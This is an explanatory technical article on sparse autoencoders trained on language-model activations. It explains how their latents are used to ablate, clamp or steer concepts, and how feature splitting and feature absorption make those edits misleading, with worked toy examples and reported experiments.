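# Feature absorption, splitting and hedging in sparse autoencoders, and how they distort interventions on a model

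## Sparse autoencoders and how their latents are used to edit a model

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activations of a language model. It rewrites each activation, a long vector of numbers, as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Many of these directions seem to match concepts that a person can name, such as a topic, a language or the first letter of a word. Researchers can therefore try to weaken a concept by subtracting its direction, or strengthen it by adding more of that direction. The edit works as intended only if the direction matches the concept, and often it doesn't. Researchers have described three ways the match fails: feature splitting, where one concept spreads over several dictionary entries; feature absorption, where the entry for a specific concept takes over part of a general one; and feature hedging,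 where one entry mixes correlated concepts.

### Activations, features and superposition

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each token position. Each layer adds to that vector the output of an attention module, which brings in information from other positions, and the output of a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information already there. The running total is called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, expresses it as the sum of the input embedding and every attention and MLP output so far. Because the stream is a sum, a vector that a researcher adds at one layer remains available to later layers unless a later component adds a vector that cancels it.

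A feature is a concept that the model represents as a direction in this space. The linear representation hypothesis is the assumption that such directions exist. If it holds, the dot product of an activation with a feature's direction approximately measures how strongly the feature is present, and adding or subtracting the direction changes the associated behaviour. Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation. It has known exceptions, such as days, months and years, which form circles in two-dimensional subspaces (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*).

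Models also appear to hold more features than their activations have dimensions, which is called superposition. The feature directions then cannot all be orthogonal, so reading off one feature also picks up a bit of the others. Shi and colleagues give an example with three feature directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is active, with strength t, the activation's dot products with the three directions are t, −t/2 and −t/2, and setting the negative values to zero recovers the feature strengths exactly. If all three are equally active, their directions sum to the zero vector, and no method can distinguish that input from one with no active features. Recovering features from superposition therefore requires a nonlinear step and few features active at once, and an SAE assumes both.

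### The equations and the loss

Write x for an activation. An SAE has many hidden units, its latents, and each latent j has an encoder direction e_j, an encoder bias b_j and a decoder direction d_j. The SAE computes a value for each latent and then a reconstruction of x:

z_j = σ(e_j · (x − b_dec) + b_j)

x̂ = b_dec + Σ_j z_j d_j

The nonlinearity σ outputs zero for most latents on any given input and a positive number for the rest. A latent fires, or is active, when z_j > 0. The decoder bias b_dec is a fixed offset. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, subtract it before encoding, as above, while Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, do not. Both versions can compute the same latents, because e_j · b_dec is the same for every input and b_j can be adjusted to offset it.

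Training minimises a loss of the form

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(z) + α L_aux

The first term is the reconstruction error. S(z) penalises codes that use many latents, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. The optional L_aux revives dead latents, which no longer fire. For a dictionary of fixed size, a sparser code generally reconstructs less well, so the first two terms trade off against each other. No term measures whether a latent matches a concept, so if blending two concepts into one latent lowers the loss, training will move towards the blend.

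Two numbers, width and L0, describe most SAEs. Width is the number of latents, which the researcher picks in advance. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) trained SAEs with widths from 3,072 to 24,576 on GPT-2 Small, while Rajamanoharan and colleagues used about 131,000 latents on Gemma 2 9B. Shi and colleagues list a dictionary of 34 million latents for Claude 3 Sonnet, of which roughly 12 million were alive. Width doesn't measure how many features the model has. L0 is the average number of active latents per input, so a lower L0 means a sparser code.

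Counting active latents gives no gradient to train on, and the main SAE designs differ in how they get around this.

The oldest method uses the ReLU function, which sets negative values to zero, and penalises the L1 norm, the sum of the latent values. L1 is an imperfect stand-in for the number of active latents, because a latent can reduce its penalty by firing just as often but more weakly. Training therefore shrinks all values towards zero. Scaling the encoder down and the decoder up would also reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction, so researchers usually hold each d_j at unit length.

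TopK SAEs drop the sparsity penalty. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) keep the k largest latent values on each input, set the rest to zero and train on reconstruction error, with an auxiliary term to reduce dead latents. This fixes L0 directly, but every token gets the same number of active latents regardless of how much there is to represent. BatchTopK keeps the n × k largest values across a batch of n inputs, so the number can vary between inputs. Bussmann and colleagues found that some inputs had a single active latent and others more than 80. At inference there is no batch to compare with, so they use a single fixed threshold, estimated from the smallest values kept in training batches.

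JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold θ_j for each latent. Values above θ_j pass through unchanged, and values below it become zero. Rajamanoharan and colleagues explain the gain over ReLU with a latent whose input is high when its feature is present and low, but still positive, when the feature is absent. With ReLU, the latent must either fire when the feature is absent or have a lower bias, which makes its value too small when the feature is present. A threshold can remove the false activations without shrinking the correct ones. The researchers penalise L0 itself, using an approximate gradient for the thresholds, but reaching a particular L0 takes some tuning of λ.

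### Features, latents and the two directions of a latent

Earlier papers used "feature" both for concepts in the model and for hidden units of the SAE. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) uses "feature" for the idealised concept and "latent" for the hidden unit, which may or may not represent that concept. We need this distinction to describe cases where a latent represents a feature incorrectly.

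A latent can misrepresent a feature through its encoder or its decoder. The encoder direction, together with the bias and threshold, works as a classifier that determines when the latent fires and how strongly. The decoder direction is the direction the latent adds to the reconstruction when it fires. In an ordinary SAE, the two directions are separate parameters, so training can make them differ whenever that lowers the loss. Some researchers build tied SAEs, in which both directions are the same vector.

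Researchers usually label a latent by looking at the text on which it fires most strongly and writing down what the examples have in common. The label is therefore based only on the encoder's behavior, and only on the inputs that activate the latent most. But an edit changes the model's activations along the latent's decoder direction, so a label that accurately describes when the latent fires can still be a poor description of what the edit adds or removes.

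### Four edits

An SAE's reconstruction is never perfect. The difference, ε = x − x̂, is the SAE error term, and Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, put it at 1–15% of the variance of the activations for their SAEs on Pythia-70M, a small open model. Feeding x̂ to the later layers in place of x would therefore change the model's behaviour before anyone had edited anything. In their experiments, removing the errors in the residual stream severely disrupted the model. The remedy is to add ε back after changing the latent. If an edit changes latent j from z_j to z_j′, the activation becomes

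x′ = x̂′ + ε = x + (z_j′ − z_j) d_j

and an edit that changes nothing leaves the model exactly as it was. The catch is that ε carries along whatever the SAE failed to capture. If a feature has strength 1 and an L1 penalty has shrunk its latent to 0.9, setting the latent to zero leaves a tenth of the feature in place.

Researchers use four edits, where x′ is again the activation afterwards:

- Ablation sets the latent to zero: x′ = x − z_j d_j.
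- Clamping holds the latent at a chosen value c: x′ = x + (c − z_j) d_j.
- Steering adds a fixed multiple of the decoder direction: x′ = x + α d_j.
- Directional ablation projects a unit direction d out of the activation: x′ = x − (d · x) d. The direction may be a latent's d_j or may come from somewhere else entirely.

Ablation and clamping depend on the encoder because their formulas include z_j, while steering and directional ablation don't use it. When the latent is inactive (z_j = 0), ablation does nothing and clamping adds the full c d_j, the same as steering with α = c. Directional ablation removes any component of the activation along d, whichever features produced it, so under superposition it also removes a small part of every feature that overlaps with d.

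Researchers measure an edit's effect by comparing a number computed from the model's output before and after. For text beginning "The teacher", for example, Marks and colleagues take the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". They also used ablation to repair a classifier trained to predict a person's profession on data in which it could be inferred from gender. On balanced test data, the classifier got the profession right only 61.9% of the time, while its output matched gender 87.4% of the time. A person read through the latents involved and picked out those irrelevant to the task. Ablating these raised accuracy on profession to 88.5% and lowered agreement with gender to 54.0%, close to chance. Editing through latents can therefore work well in at least some settings.

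### A case in which every edit does what its label says

Suppose a model has two features with orthogonal unit directions, f1 for "starts with S" and f2 for "is the word *short*". Since *short* starts with S, f2 never occurs without f1, so f1 is called the parent feature and f2 the child. The possible activations are 0, f1 (for any other word starting with S) and f1 + f2 (for *short*). Suppose also that the SAE has one latent per feature, a ReLU and no biases, with encoder and decoder directions e_1 = d_1 = f1 and e_2 = d_2 = f2. On f1 + f2, both latents take the value 1 and the SAE reconstructs the activation exactly, so the error term is zero.

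| Edit | Result on 0 | Result on f1 | Result on f1 + f2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate latent 1 | 0 | 0 | f2 |
| Ablate latent 2 | 0 | f1 | f1 |
| Clamp latent 1 at 3 | 3f1 | 3f1 | 3f1 + f2 |
| Steer by 2d_1 | 2f1 | 3f1 | 3f1 + f2 |
| Steer by d_2 | f2 | f1 + f2 | f1 + 2f2 |
| Directional ablation of d_1 | 0 | 0 | f2 |

Ablating the "starts with S" latent removes that feature from every word that has it, including *short*, and changes nothing else. Ablating the "short" latent does not change the model's information about the first letter. Clamping sets f1 to the same level on every input, while steering adds to the existing level. Ablation and directional ablation of f1 agree in every column because z_1 equals f1 · x exactly. They would differ if the encoder's estimate of how much f1 the activation contains were wrong.

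Training can produce a dictionary this clean. In a toy experiment from the absorption paper, Chanin and colleagues placed four orthogonal features in a 50-dimensional space, let one fire on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each, and trained an L1 SAE with four latents on 100 million samples. When the features fired independently, the SAE learned one latent per feature and its decoder directions matched the true ones. These conditions are favorable because there are as many latents as features, the feature directions don't overlap, and there are no parent–child pairs. The last condition does not hold for f1 and f2 in the table, which are parent and child.

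### Checking a latent against a concept

The true feature directions are known in a toy model but not in a language model, so researchers need an outside reference for what a latent should do. They usually use a linear probe, a simple classifier (typically logistic regression) trained on activations with labelled examples of a concept. To probe for a word's first letter, Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B short spelling prompts and took the residual stream at the word in question. They trained the probe on 80% of the words and tested it on the rest. The probe's weight vector, called the probe direction, estimates the feature's direction independently of the SAE. Researchers can project it out of the activation like any other direction.

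A good probe shows that the information is present in a readable form, but it takes an intervention to determine whether the model uses it. Shi and colleagues point out that many properties are linearly readable even in randomly initialised networks.

A k-sparse probe detects a concept using only k latents, so varying k shows how few are enough. Chanin and colleagues first train a probe on all the latents with an L1 penalty on its weights, then keep the k latents with the largest weights and train an ordinary probe on just those. With k = 1, this finds the single latent that best tracks the concept.

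Precision and recall measure how well a latent works as a classifier. Precision is the share of its firings that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases on which it fires. Suppose a text contains 100 words in S and a latent fires on 80 words, 72 of them among the 100. Its precision is 0.9, its recall is 0.72, and its F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, is 0.8. The latent's strongest examples would look flawless, since low recall shows up only in the words on which it doesn't fire. Ablation subtracts nothing on the 28 words in S that the latent misses, because z_j is zero there.

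## Feature splitting: one latent becomes several in a larger dictionary

When a latent has low recall for a concept, other latents in the dictionary can fire on all the remaining cases. This often happens when researchers train a wider SAE on the same activations. The wider SAE has several latents for a concept that had one in the narrower SAE, and each fires on part of the concept's inputs. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) named this feature splitting.

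"Towards Monosemanticity" describes SAEs of many widths trained on the MLP of a one-layer transformer. In the SAE with 512 latents, one fired on base64, an encoding that writes arbitrary data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. The SAE with 4,096 latents had three base64 latents, and the one with 16,384 had many more. Of the three, one responded more to letters and another more to digits. The third fired on base64 strings that encode ordinary text, which the researchers worked out after noticing that it responded strongly to a token that decodes to six spaces. Together the three seemed to cover the same tokens as the single latent in the narrow SAE.

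The latents also differed in their effects on the model's predictions. The digit latent gave much lower scores to digits as the next token. Bricken and colleagues attribute this to the tokenizer, which would have merged two adjacent digits into one token, so a token holding a single digit is normally followed by something else. The model had learned this distinction, which nobody had set out to find.

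In mathematical and scientific text, Bricken and colleagues found latents that both split and merged from one width to the next, so splitting doesn't produce a strict tree. They conjecture that there is an idealised set of features, many of which form tight clusters with similar directions, and that a small dictionary represents roughly the same features with coarser latents. If so, a narrow SAE summarises these features, and choosing the right width matters less than it might seem. The conjecture would also explain some odd latents in narrow SAEs, such as one that fires on the token "P" wherever it starts a word. In wider SAEs, they found many "P" latents, each for a different context.

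### Why the loss rewards splitting

A small example shows where the gain comes from. Let f be a unit direction for "starts with L" and u an orthogonal unit direction for capitalisation. Suppose the activation is f + 0.3u for capitalised words in L and f − 0.3u for lowercase ones. An SAE could represent these words in three ways:

| Decoder directions | Squared error | Active latents per word | L1 norm |
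|---|---|---|---|
| f only | 0.09 | 1 | 1.00 |
| f, u and −u | 0 | 2 | 1.30 |
| f + 0.3u and f − 0.3u, scaled to unit length | 0 | 1 | 1.04 |

The split, shown in the last row, removes the error while keeping one latent active per word, and it raises the L1 norm by only 4%. The two decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.83, so they would be close neighbours in the dictionary, like the latents in the clusters in *Towards Monosemanticity*. The split helps only because the two decoder directions differ. If both decoder directions were f, the error, the number of active latents and the L1 norm would all match the first row, and training would not favour the split.

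Optimising for sparsity can favour splitting a latent even when reconstruction is already perfect. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, describe a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can learn six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, and a blue square activates two of them. A larger SAE can learn nine latents, one for each combination, and a blue square activates only one. The "blue square" latent adds no information, but it halves the number of active latents. The number of combinations grows quickly (ten colours and ten shapes need 100 latents instead of 20), so mainly wide SAEs can represent features this way.

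Some features also have more than one dimension, like the circle of weekdays mentioned earlier. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) shows that such a feature must split if the SAE reconstructs it accurately and allows fewer latents to be active at once than the feature has dimensions. For points on a circle in a plane, an SAE that allows only one active latent needs 32 latents to keep the squared error below 1% everywhere, because each latent covers only a short arc around its own direction. If two latents can be active together, three directions 120 degrees apart reconstruct every point exactly. Each of the 32 latents would have a sensible label, such as a particular part of the week, but none of them would show that the model represents the week as a circle.

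### A random dictionary that beats the two true directions

In all these cases, the extra latents capture structure in the data. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, tested whether an SAE would split a feature that has no finer structure. Their toy distribution picks μ or −μ with equal probability, where μ is a vector of length 2 in 100 dimensions, and adds Gaussian noise with variance 1 in every dimension. The two groups are over 95% separable. A person would want two latents, one for each group.

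They compared two dictionaries on the usual loss with an L1 penalty of weight λ. The first has two latents, with encoder and decoder directions along μ and −μ and equal encoder biases. Only the encoder's scale and bias remained free, and they chose the best pair at each λ by grid search. The second has 1,000 latents and was not trained. They drew its encoder vectors at random from the data distribution and multiplied them all by a constant tuned for each λ. They used the same vectors at unit length as decoders and fixed every bias at about −2.35.

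The random dictionary had the lower loss at every λ up to about 7. Above that, the two-latent dictionary fires on fewer than 2% of inputs. More data wouldn't reverse the result, because the researchers estimated the expected loss of both dictionaries and the random one isn't fitted to any sample. When they trained SAEs with many latents on this distribution, many of the latents also stayed in use across values of λ. Shi and colleagues conclude in their survey that splitting a latent can lower the loss even when the data has no finer structure.

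The argument rests on several assumptions. The "random" vectors are not fully random, since they come from the data and their scale is tuned. The two-latent SAE used for comparison belongs to one symmetric family. Trained two-latent SAEs approached this form for λ between 1 and 3, but the comparison is a numerical search and doesn't rule out a better two-latent SAE.

The noise matters most. By my calculation, it contributes 100 of an activation's expected squared length of 104. Two latents along a single line can't bring the expected error below 99, while a thousand latents pointing in all directions can reduce it further. So the extra latents may be reconstructing noise more than dividing up the two groups. How far this applies to a language model depends on how much of its activations acts as noise for an SAE, which nobody knows.

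Makelov and colleagues also saw splitting in GPT-2 Small. They used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", where the right continuation is the name that appears only once. That name comes either first or second, so its position is a binary attribute. SAEs trained on this task spread the attribute over at least ten latents. According to Shi and colleagues' summary, these latents fire on small, mostly separate sets of prompts with no evident meaning. This looks much less like the discovery of a hidden distinction than the base64 case does.

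### Uppercase and lowercase L

Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on the Gemma 2 models, contains a cleaner split. In a layer 0 SAE for Gemma 2 2B, with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 105, Chanin and colleagues found two latents whose encoder directions align with the probe for words starting with L. Latent 7112 fires on tokens that start with a lowercase "l", and latent 7657 on tokens that start with an uppercase "L". Chanin and colleagues don't consider this a problem in itself, because both latents are easy to identify and some tasks may require the finer distinction.

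K-sparse probes can detect such splits. If going from k latents to k + 1 significantly raises the probe's F1 score, the extra latent carries a meaningful part of the concept, and the k + 1 latents are probably a split. For L, the score jumps between k = 1 and k = 2.

The test needs a cut-off for what counts as a jump in the F1 score, such as a rise of more than 0.03. Suppose 60 of 100 words in L are lowercase and 40 are uppercase, and one latent detects exactly the lowercase words while another detects exactly the uppercase ones. The lowercase latent alone has a recall of 0.6 and an F1 score of 0.75. Adding the uppercase latent raises the score to 1, and this rise of 0.25 counts as a split. Now suppose one latent already detects 95 of the 100 words, and a second fires on just one of the missing five. The score rises from 0.974 to 0.980, which is too little to count as a split.

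A cut-off of this kind can detect a split into a few large pieces but misses a split into many small ones. If a hundred latents each detected a single word in L, going from one latent to two would raise the score by only 0.02, and each later step would add less, so the test would miss the split.

### Moving latents between dictionaries

A k-sparse probe finds splits only in concepts that a researcher has already chosen. Leask and colleagues instead compared whole dictionaries to test whether SAEs find canonical units, meaning a set of units that is unique, complete and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). They trained eight SAEs on the layer 8 residual stream of GPT-2 Small, with widths from 768 to 98,304, and repeated the comparison on two Gemma Scope SAEs.

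Their method, SAE stitching, takes a latent from a larger SAE, adds it to a smaller one and measures the change in reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent added information that the smaller SAE lacked, and they call it a novel latent. If the error rises, the latent duplicated information the smaller SAE already had. They call it a reconstruction latent, and it should replace its counterparts in the smaller SAE.

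Testing every combination would take too long, so they classify latents by the cosine similarity between decoder directions. A latent counts as novel if its highest similarity to any latent in the smaller SAE is below 0.7 for GPT-2 or 0.4 for Gemma. They chose both thresholds by inspecting how similarity related to the change in error. For swaps, they link every pair of latents above the threshold and exchange each connected group together.

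Both kinds are common. Of the 1,536 latents in their second-smallest GPT-2 SAE, 657 have no close match in the 768-latent SAE. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller SAE have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. The smaller SAE's error is 3.29 on inputs where this latent fires and 2.70 elsewhere. Adding all the novel latents to the smaller SAE cuts its error by almost 10%. So some of a wider SAE's extra latents capture new information rather than splitting old latents.

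Swapping in the reconstruction latents almost always lowers L0, as expected if the wider SAE represents similar information with fewer active latents. The effect on reconstruction error is less clear. Leask and colleagues report that swaps improve reconstruction on average, but they describe a plot in their appendix as showing that swaps generally increase the error. Both could be true if a few swaps greatly reduce the error.

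The mismatches between SAEs of different widths seem to come mainly from width rather than from chance differences between training runs. When the researchers compared SAEs of equal width, 94% of latents had a match above 0.7, compared with about 57% between widths 768 and 1,536.

Some reconstruction latents closely resembled several latents of the smaller SAE. A latent that had only split off from a broader one should closely resemble just that one, so this pattern suggests that these latents represent combinations, such as "blue square".

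### Splitting the latents themselves

To test whether latents are combinations of other features, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE. The meta-SAE has 2,304 meta-latents and reconstructs each decoder direction as a sum of, on average, about four meta-latent directions.

The decoder direction of a latent for Albert Einstein decomposed into meta-latents for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. A rugby latent decomposed into meta-latents for sports activities, sports leagues, Ireland, and words starting with R. If the decomposition is right, the Einstein latent adds some of the "starts with E" direction whenever it fires, which its label doesn't indicate.

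The meta-latents also resemble latents that a small SAE learns directly from the model's activations. When the researchers replaced the meta-SAE's decoder directions with the nearest ones from an ordinary SAE of similar size and retrained the encoder, reconstruction became only slightly worse. To check the labels, they gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a latent's active meta-latents and asked it to pick the matching latent out of five. It picked correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% expected from guessing.

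This is good evidence that many latents in wide SAEs are compounds, but the meta-SAE explains only 55% of the variance of the decoder directions. Shi and colleagues add that the method uses only decoder weights, without testing activations or interventions, and that the stitching threshold divides a continuous range of similarities. Neither experiment can show whether the model treats "Einstein" as one unit or as several.

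The two experiments favor different widths, because narrow SAEs miss information and wide SAEs contain more compound latents. Reconstruction error doesn't identify a best width, since it kept falling across the whole range, from 2.72 at width 768 to 1.14 at width 98,304. When Leask and colleagues used the best single latent to classify text on eight datasets, the effect of width on accuracy varied by dataset. They conclude that no width gives a unique and complete list of atomic features, and they advise trying several widths for the task at hand. Their study covers only two language models and no SAE on the scale of those for Claude 3 Sonnet.

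### Pieces with the same decoder and pieces with different ones

Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) formalize splitting in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* One SAE has a parent latent with value z and decoder direction d. The other has one latent for each of the sets A_1, A_2 and so on, which don't overlap and together cover all inputs. Latent i has the same decoder direction d, and its value is z on inputs in A_i and zero elsewhere. Exactly one of these latents can fire on any input, so their contributions add up to z d, the same as the parent's.

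Two common ways of comparing latents give different results for such a split. The pieces have the same decoder direction as the parent and each other, but the activation similarity between any two pieces, meaning the cosine between their values across inputs, is zero. Each piece's activation similarity to the parent is √(m_i/m), where m is the average of z² and m_i is the part of that average that comes from A_i. Three equal pieces would each score 0.58 against the parent, and a piece with 1% of the total would score 0.1. A researcher who matches latents by activation similarity could easily overlook small pieces.

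In the same framework, absorption changes the specific latent's decoder to a mixture of the specific and general directions, and the general latent stops activating on those inputs. Different decoders aren't enough to distinguish absorption from splitting, because the decoders in real splits can differ too. For example, the base64 latents for letters and digits promote different next tokens. In a one-layer model those effects follow almost directly from the decoder, so the latents' decoders must differ. The earlier calculation also suggests that decoders differ in real splits, since a split with identical decoders doesn't lower the loss.

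Similar decoders are weak evidence that two pieces of a split latent do the same thing in the model. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that two latents with nearly parallel decoders can have opposite effects on the output, to a first approximation, if the later layers don't respond to the component the decoders share. This can happen at a cosine similarity of 0.98, far above the 0.7 used in stitching.

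### Fault or level of detail

Researchers disagree about whether splitting is a defect. Bricken and colleagues treat it as a change of resolution, useful for studying a behaviour first coarsely and then in detail. Makelov and colleagues call it over-splitting, and *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* describes one feature broken into fragments. *C²R* (2026), which proposes an additional training term, lists both splitting and absorption as problems to mitigate. Adding that term made no significant difference to how well a language model could describe individual latents. Such descriptions are scored one latent at a time, so a dictionary full of fragments can still score well.

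Much of the disagreement is about whether the latents produced by a split match distinctions that the model uses. The base64 digit latents do, because the model predicts different tokens after a digit. There is no sign that the latents for the position attribute in GPT-2 do, and the random-dictionary argument shows that an SAE may split a feature even when the model doesn't use the distinction. A split alone is therefore no evidence of finer structure in the model. Ablating the latents one at a time and comparing the effects would directly test whether the model uses the distinction, but Shi and colleagues found no study that had done this for the GPT-2 split.

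Even an arbitrary split is manageable if a researcher can find all the pieces. Absorption is worse because it leaves gaps that are hard to notice. The latent for the general concept appears complete, but the missing cases fall under latents with unrelated labels. To tell splitting from absorption, a researcher can check whether the pieces together cover the concept. For words that start with L, this means counting the labelled examples on which latent 7112 or latent 7657 fires. If at least one fires on nearly all of them, the concept has split. If neither fires on a word but the probe still detects its first letter, there is a gap.

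The list of pieces has to be fixed before counting, for example with the F1 test. Otherwise one could close any gap by adding a latent for each missing word, and every case of absorption would pass as a split. A gap can also have more than one cause. The latent's threshold may be too high for that word, which leaves the missing direction in the error term. In absorption, another latent fires on the word and writes the missing direction instead.

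## Feature absorption: a specific latent takes over a general concept

Suppose an SAE has one latent for "starts with S" and another for the word *short*. To represent *short* faithfully, it has to fire both. But firing one latent can give the same reconstruction, if the "short" latent's decoder also contains the "starts with S" direction and the "starts with S" latent stays silent. Chanin and colleagues named this feature absorption, because the specific latent absorbs the general direction. Side by side, the two solutions are:

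| Latent | Ideal encoder fires on | Ideal decoder writes | Absorbed encoder fires on | Absorbed decoder writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | words starting with S | "starts with S" | words starting with S, except *short* | "starts with S" |
| 2 | *short* | "short" | *short* | "short" + "starts with S" |

Only latent 1's encoder and latent 2's decoder change. Latent 1 still writes the right direction whenever it fires, and latent 2 still fires on the right word, so you can't detect the problem from the words that activate either latent. Chanin and colleagues found this pattern for *short* in an SAE trained on Gemma 2 2B.

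This kind of gap can occur only where a more specific latent fires. Absorption therefore doesn't come from a shortage of latents, unlike hedging, which happens when the dictionary has no latent for a correlated feature.

*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses "absorption" for a different phenomenon, in which the latents for apple, banana and pear collapse into a single "fruit" direction. The child latents are lost and the parent remains, whereas in the *short* example the parent's latent fails to fire. The paper compares two ways of coding an input with k active children, each consisting of the shared direction plus a part of its own with squared length α². Coding every child separately incurs a sparsity penalty of λk. Coding only the shared direction incurs a penalty of λ and leaves an error of α²k, so it gives a lower total loss when λ exceeds α²k/(k − 1). With only one active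 child, it always gives a higher loss.

### The proof, premise by premise

Chanin and colleagues prove that absorption lowers the loss in a small model. They make four assumptions about the data and the SAE:

- The features are orthogonal unit vectors. Each is either absent or present with strength 1, and an activation is the sum of the features present.
- The child f2 never occurs without the parent f1. The activation is f1 + f2 with probability p11, f1 alone with probability p10, and otherwise contains neither.
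- The SAE uses a ReLU and has no biases. Its other latents represent the other features perfectly, so they drop out of the comparison.
- The loss is the squared reconstruction error plus λ times the L1 norm, with λ above zero.

They then define the dictionaries to compare. A single number δ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the parent direction the child's latent has absorbed:

e_1 = f1 − δf2 and d_1 = f1

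e_2 = f2 and d_2 = f2 + δf1

Setting δ = 0 gives the ideal solution and δ = 1 the fully absorbed one.

When the activation is f1, latent 1 is 1 and latent 2 is 0, so the reconstruction is f1. When the activation is f1 + f2, latent 1 is 1 − δ and latent 2 is 1, so the reconstruction is (1 − δ)f1 + (f2 + δf1) = f1 + f2. When the activation is zero, neither latent fires. The reconstruction error is therefore zero for every δ, and raising δ only means that latent 2 contributes more of the f1 in f1 + f2 and latent 1 contributes less.

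The L1 norm does change. It is 1 on f1 and 2 − δ on f1 + f2, so its expected value is

p11(2 − δ) + p10

which falls as δ rises. If the child is present on 5% of inputs and the parent occurs alone on another 20%, the expected L1 norm falls from 0.30 to 0.25. Because the error stays at zero throughout, any positive λ favours δ = 1, however small it is. The saving is proportional to p11, so absorbing a common word pays more than absorbing a rare one.

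The proof depends on the child never appearing alone. If the input were f2 by itself, latent 2 would still write f2 + δf1, which adds a squared error of δ². If such inputs had probability q, the best δ in this family would be λp11/(2q), capped at 1. This formula is not in the paper but follows from setting the derivative of the loss to zero. Absorption is therefore reduced, but not eliminated, when the child sometimes appears alone.

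### Unit-length decoders and L0

Two checks, worked out here, test how far the saving depends on the details of the proof.

The length of d_2 in the proof grows from 1 to √2 as δ rises. A longer decoder lowers the L1 norm even without absorption, so part of the saving might come from the length alone. If we rescale d_2 to unit length, latent 2 has to fire at √(1 + δ²), and the expected L1 norm becomes p11(1 − δ + √(1 + δ²)) + p10. This still decreases until δ = 1, but only to about 0.27. So about 40% of the original saving came from the longer decoder, and the rest came from absorption.

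The other check replaces the L1 norm with L0, which newer SAEs limit directly.

| δ | L1 as in the proof | L1 with unit decoders | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.275 | 0.281 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 0.255 | 0.272 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.271 | 0.25 |

L0 stays at 0.30 until δ reaches 1, because latent 1 still fires on f1 + f2, however weakly. An L0 penalty therefore decreases only at the last step towards absorption, whereas an L1 penalty decreases gradually along the way. A JumpReLU threshold makes L0 drop at a smaller δ. With a threshold of 0.1, latent 1 stops firing on f1 + f2 once δ passes 0.9, which leaves a squared error of about 0.01 on those inputs.

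Shi and colleagues point out that the proof covers only a one-parameter family, with orthogonal features, equal strengths, decoders of varying length and no biases. It doesn't show that absorption occurs in the best dictionary overall. Chanin and colleagues similarly claim only that training favours absorption if the SAE learns weights of this form.

### Training on a parent and a child

To test whether training finds such weights, Chanin and colleagues returned to the toy model in which their SAE had learned one clean latent for each of four independent features. They made one feature with a 5% firing rate fire only when the 25% feature did, and kept everything else the same, including each feature's overall firing rate and the SAE's four latents.

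The SAE learned the absorbed solution. The parent latent still had the correct decoder direction, but its encoder had gained a negative component along the child direction, and it no longer fired when the child feature was present. The child latent's decoder combined the parent and child directions. The SAE still recovered the two features outside the hierarchy as cleanly as before.

This is convincing for the toy setting, because only the hierarchy changed, but that setting is very small. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) provides a larger one, in which features form many trees and a child can fire only when its parent is active. The researcher can also make a child's strength depend on its parent's.

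### Partial absorption

In the experiment above, every feature fired with a strength of exactly 1. Chanin and colleagues then let the parent's strength vary around 1, with a stated variance of 0.1. In a separate run, they kept the strengths fixed but had the child appear without the parent 5% of the time. The table gives sample inputs from both runs.

| Experiment | Parent strength | Child strength | Parent's latent | Child's latent |
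|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varying strength | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Varying strength | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| Varying strength | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| Varying strength | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |
| 95% co-occurrence | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 95% co-occurrence | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.05 |
| 95% co-occurrence | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.95 |

When the strength varies, the parent's latent still fires alongside the child's, but at about a fifth of its proper value. If the parent is weak enough, its latent doesn't fire at all. The researchers call this partial absorption.

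These values closely fit the family from the proof. With δ = 0.78 and unit-length decoders, the child's latent should fire at √(1 + 0.78²) = 1.27, and the parent's latent at the parent's strength minus 0.78. For parent strengths of 1, 0.9 and 0.75, that gives 0.22, 0.12 and zero. The SAE seems to have stopped most of the way along the family.

Absorption stays partial because the child's latent always writes the same amount of f1, about 0.78, whatever the parent's actual strength. With full absorption, the reconstruction would be wrong whenever the parent's strength differed from 1. Chanin and colleagues describe the weak firing of the parent's latent as a correction that adds back the missing f1. This correction can only add f1, because a latent can't take a negative value. When the parent's strength is below 0.78, the child's latent writes too much f1 and no latent removes the excess.

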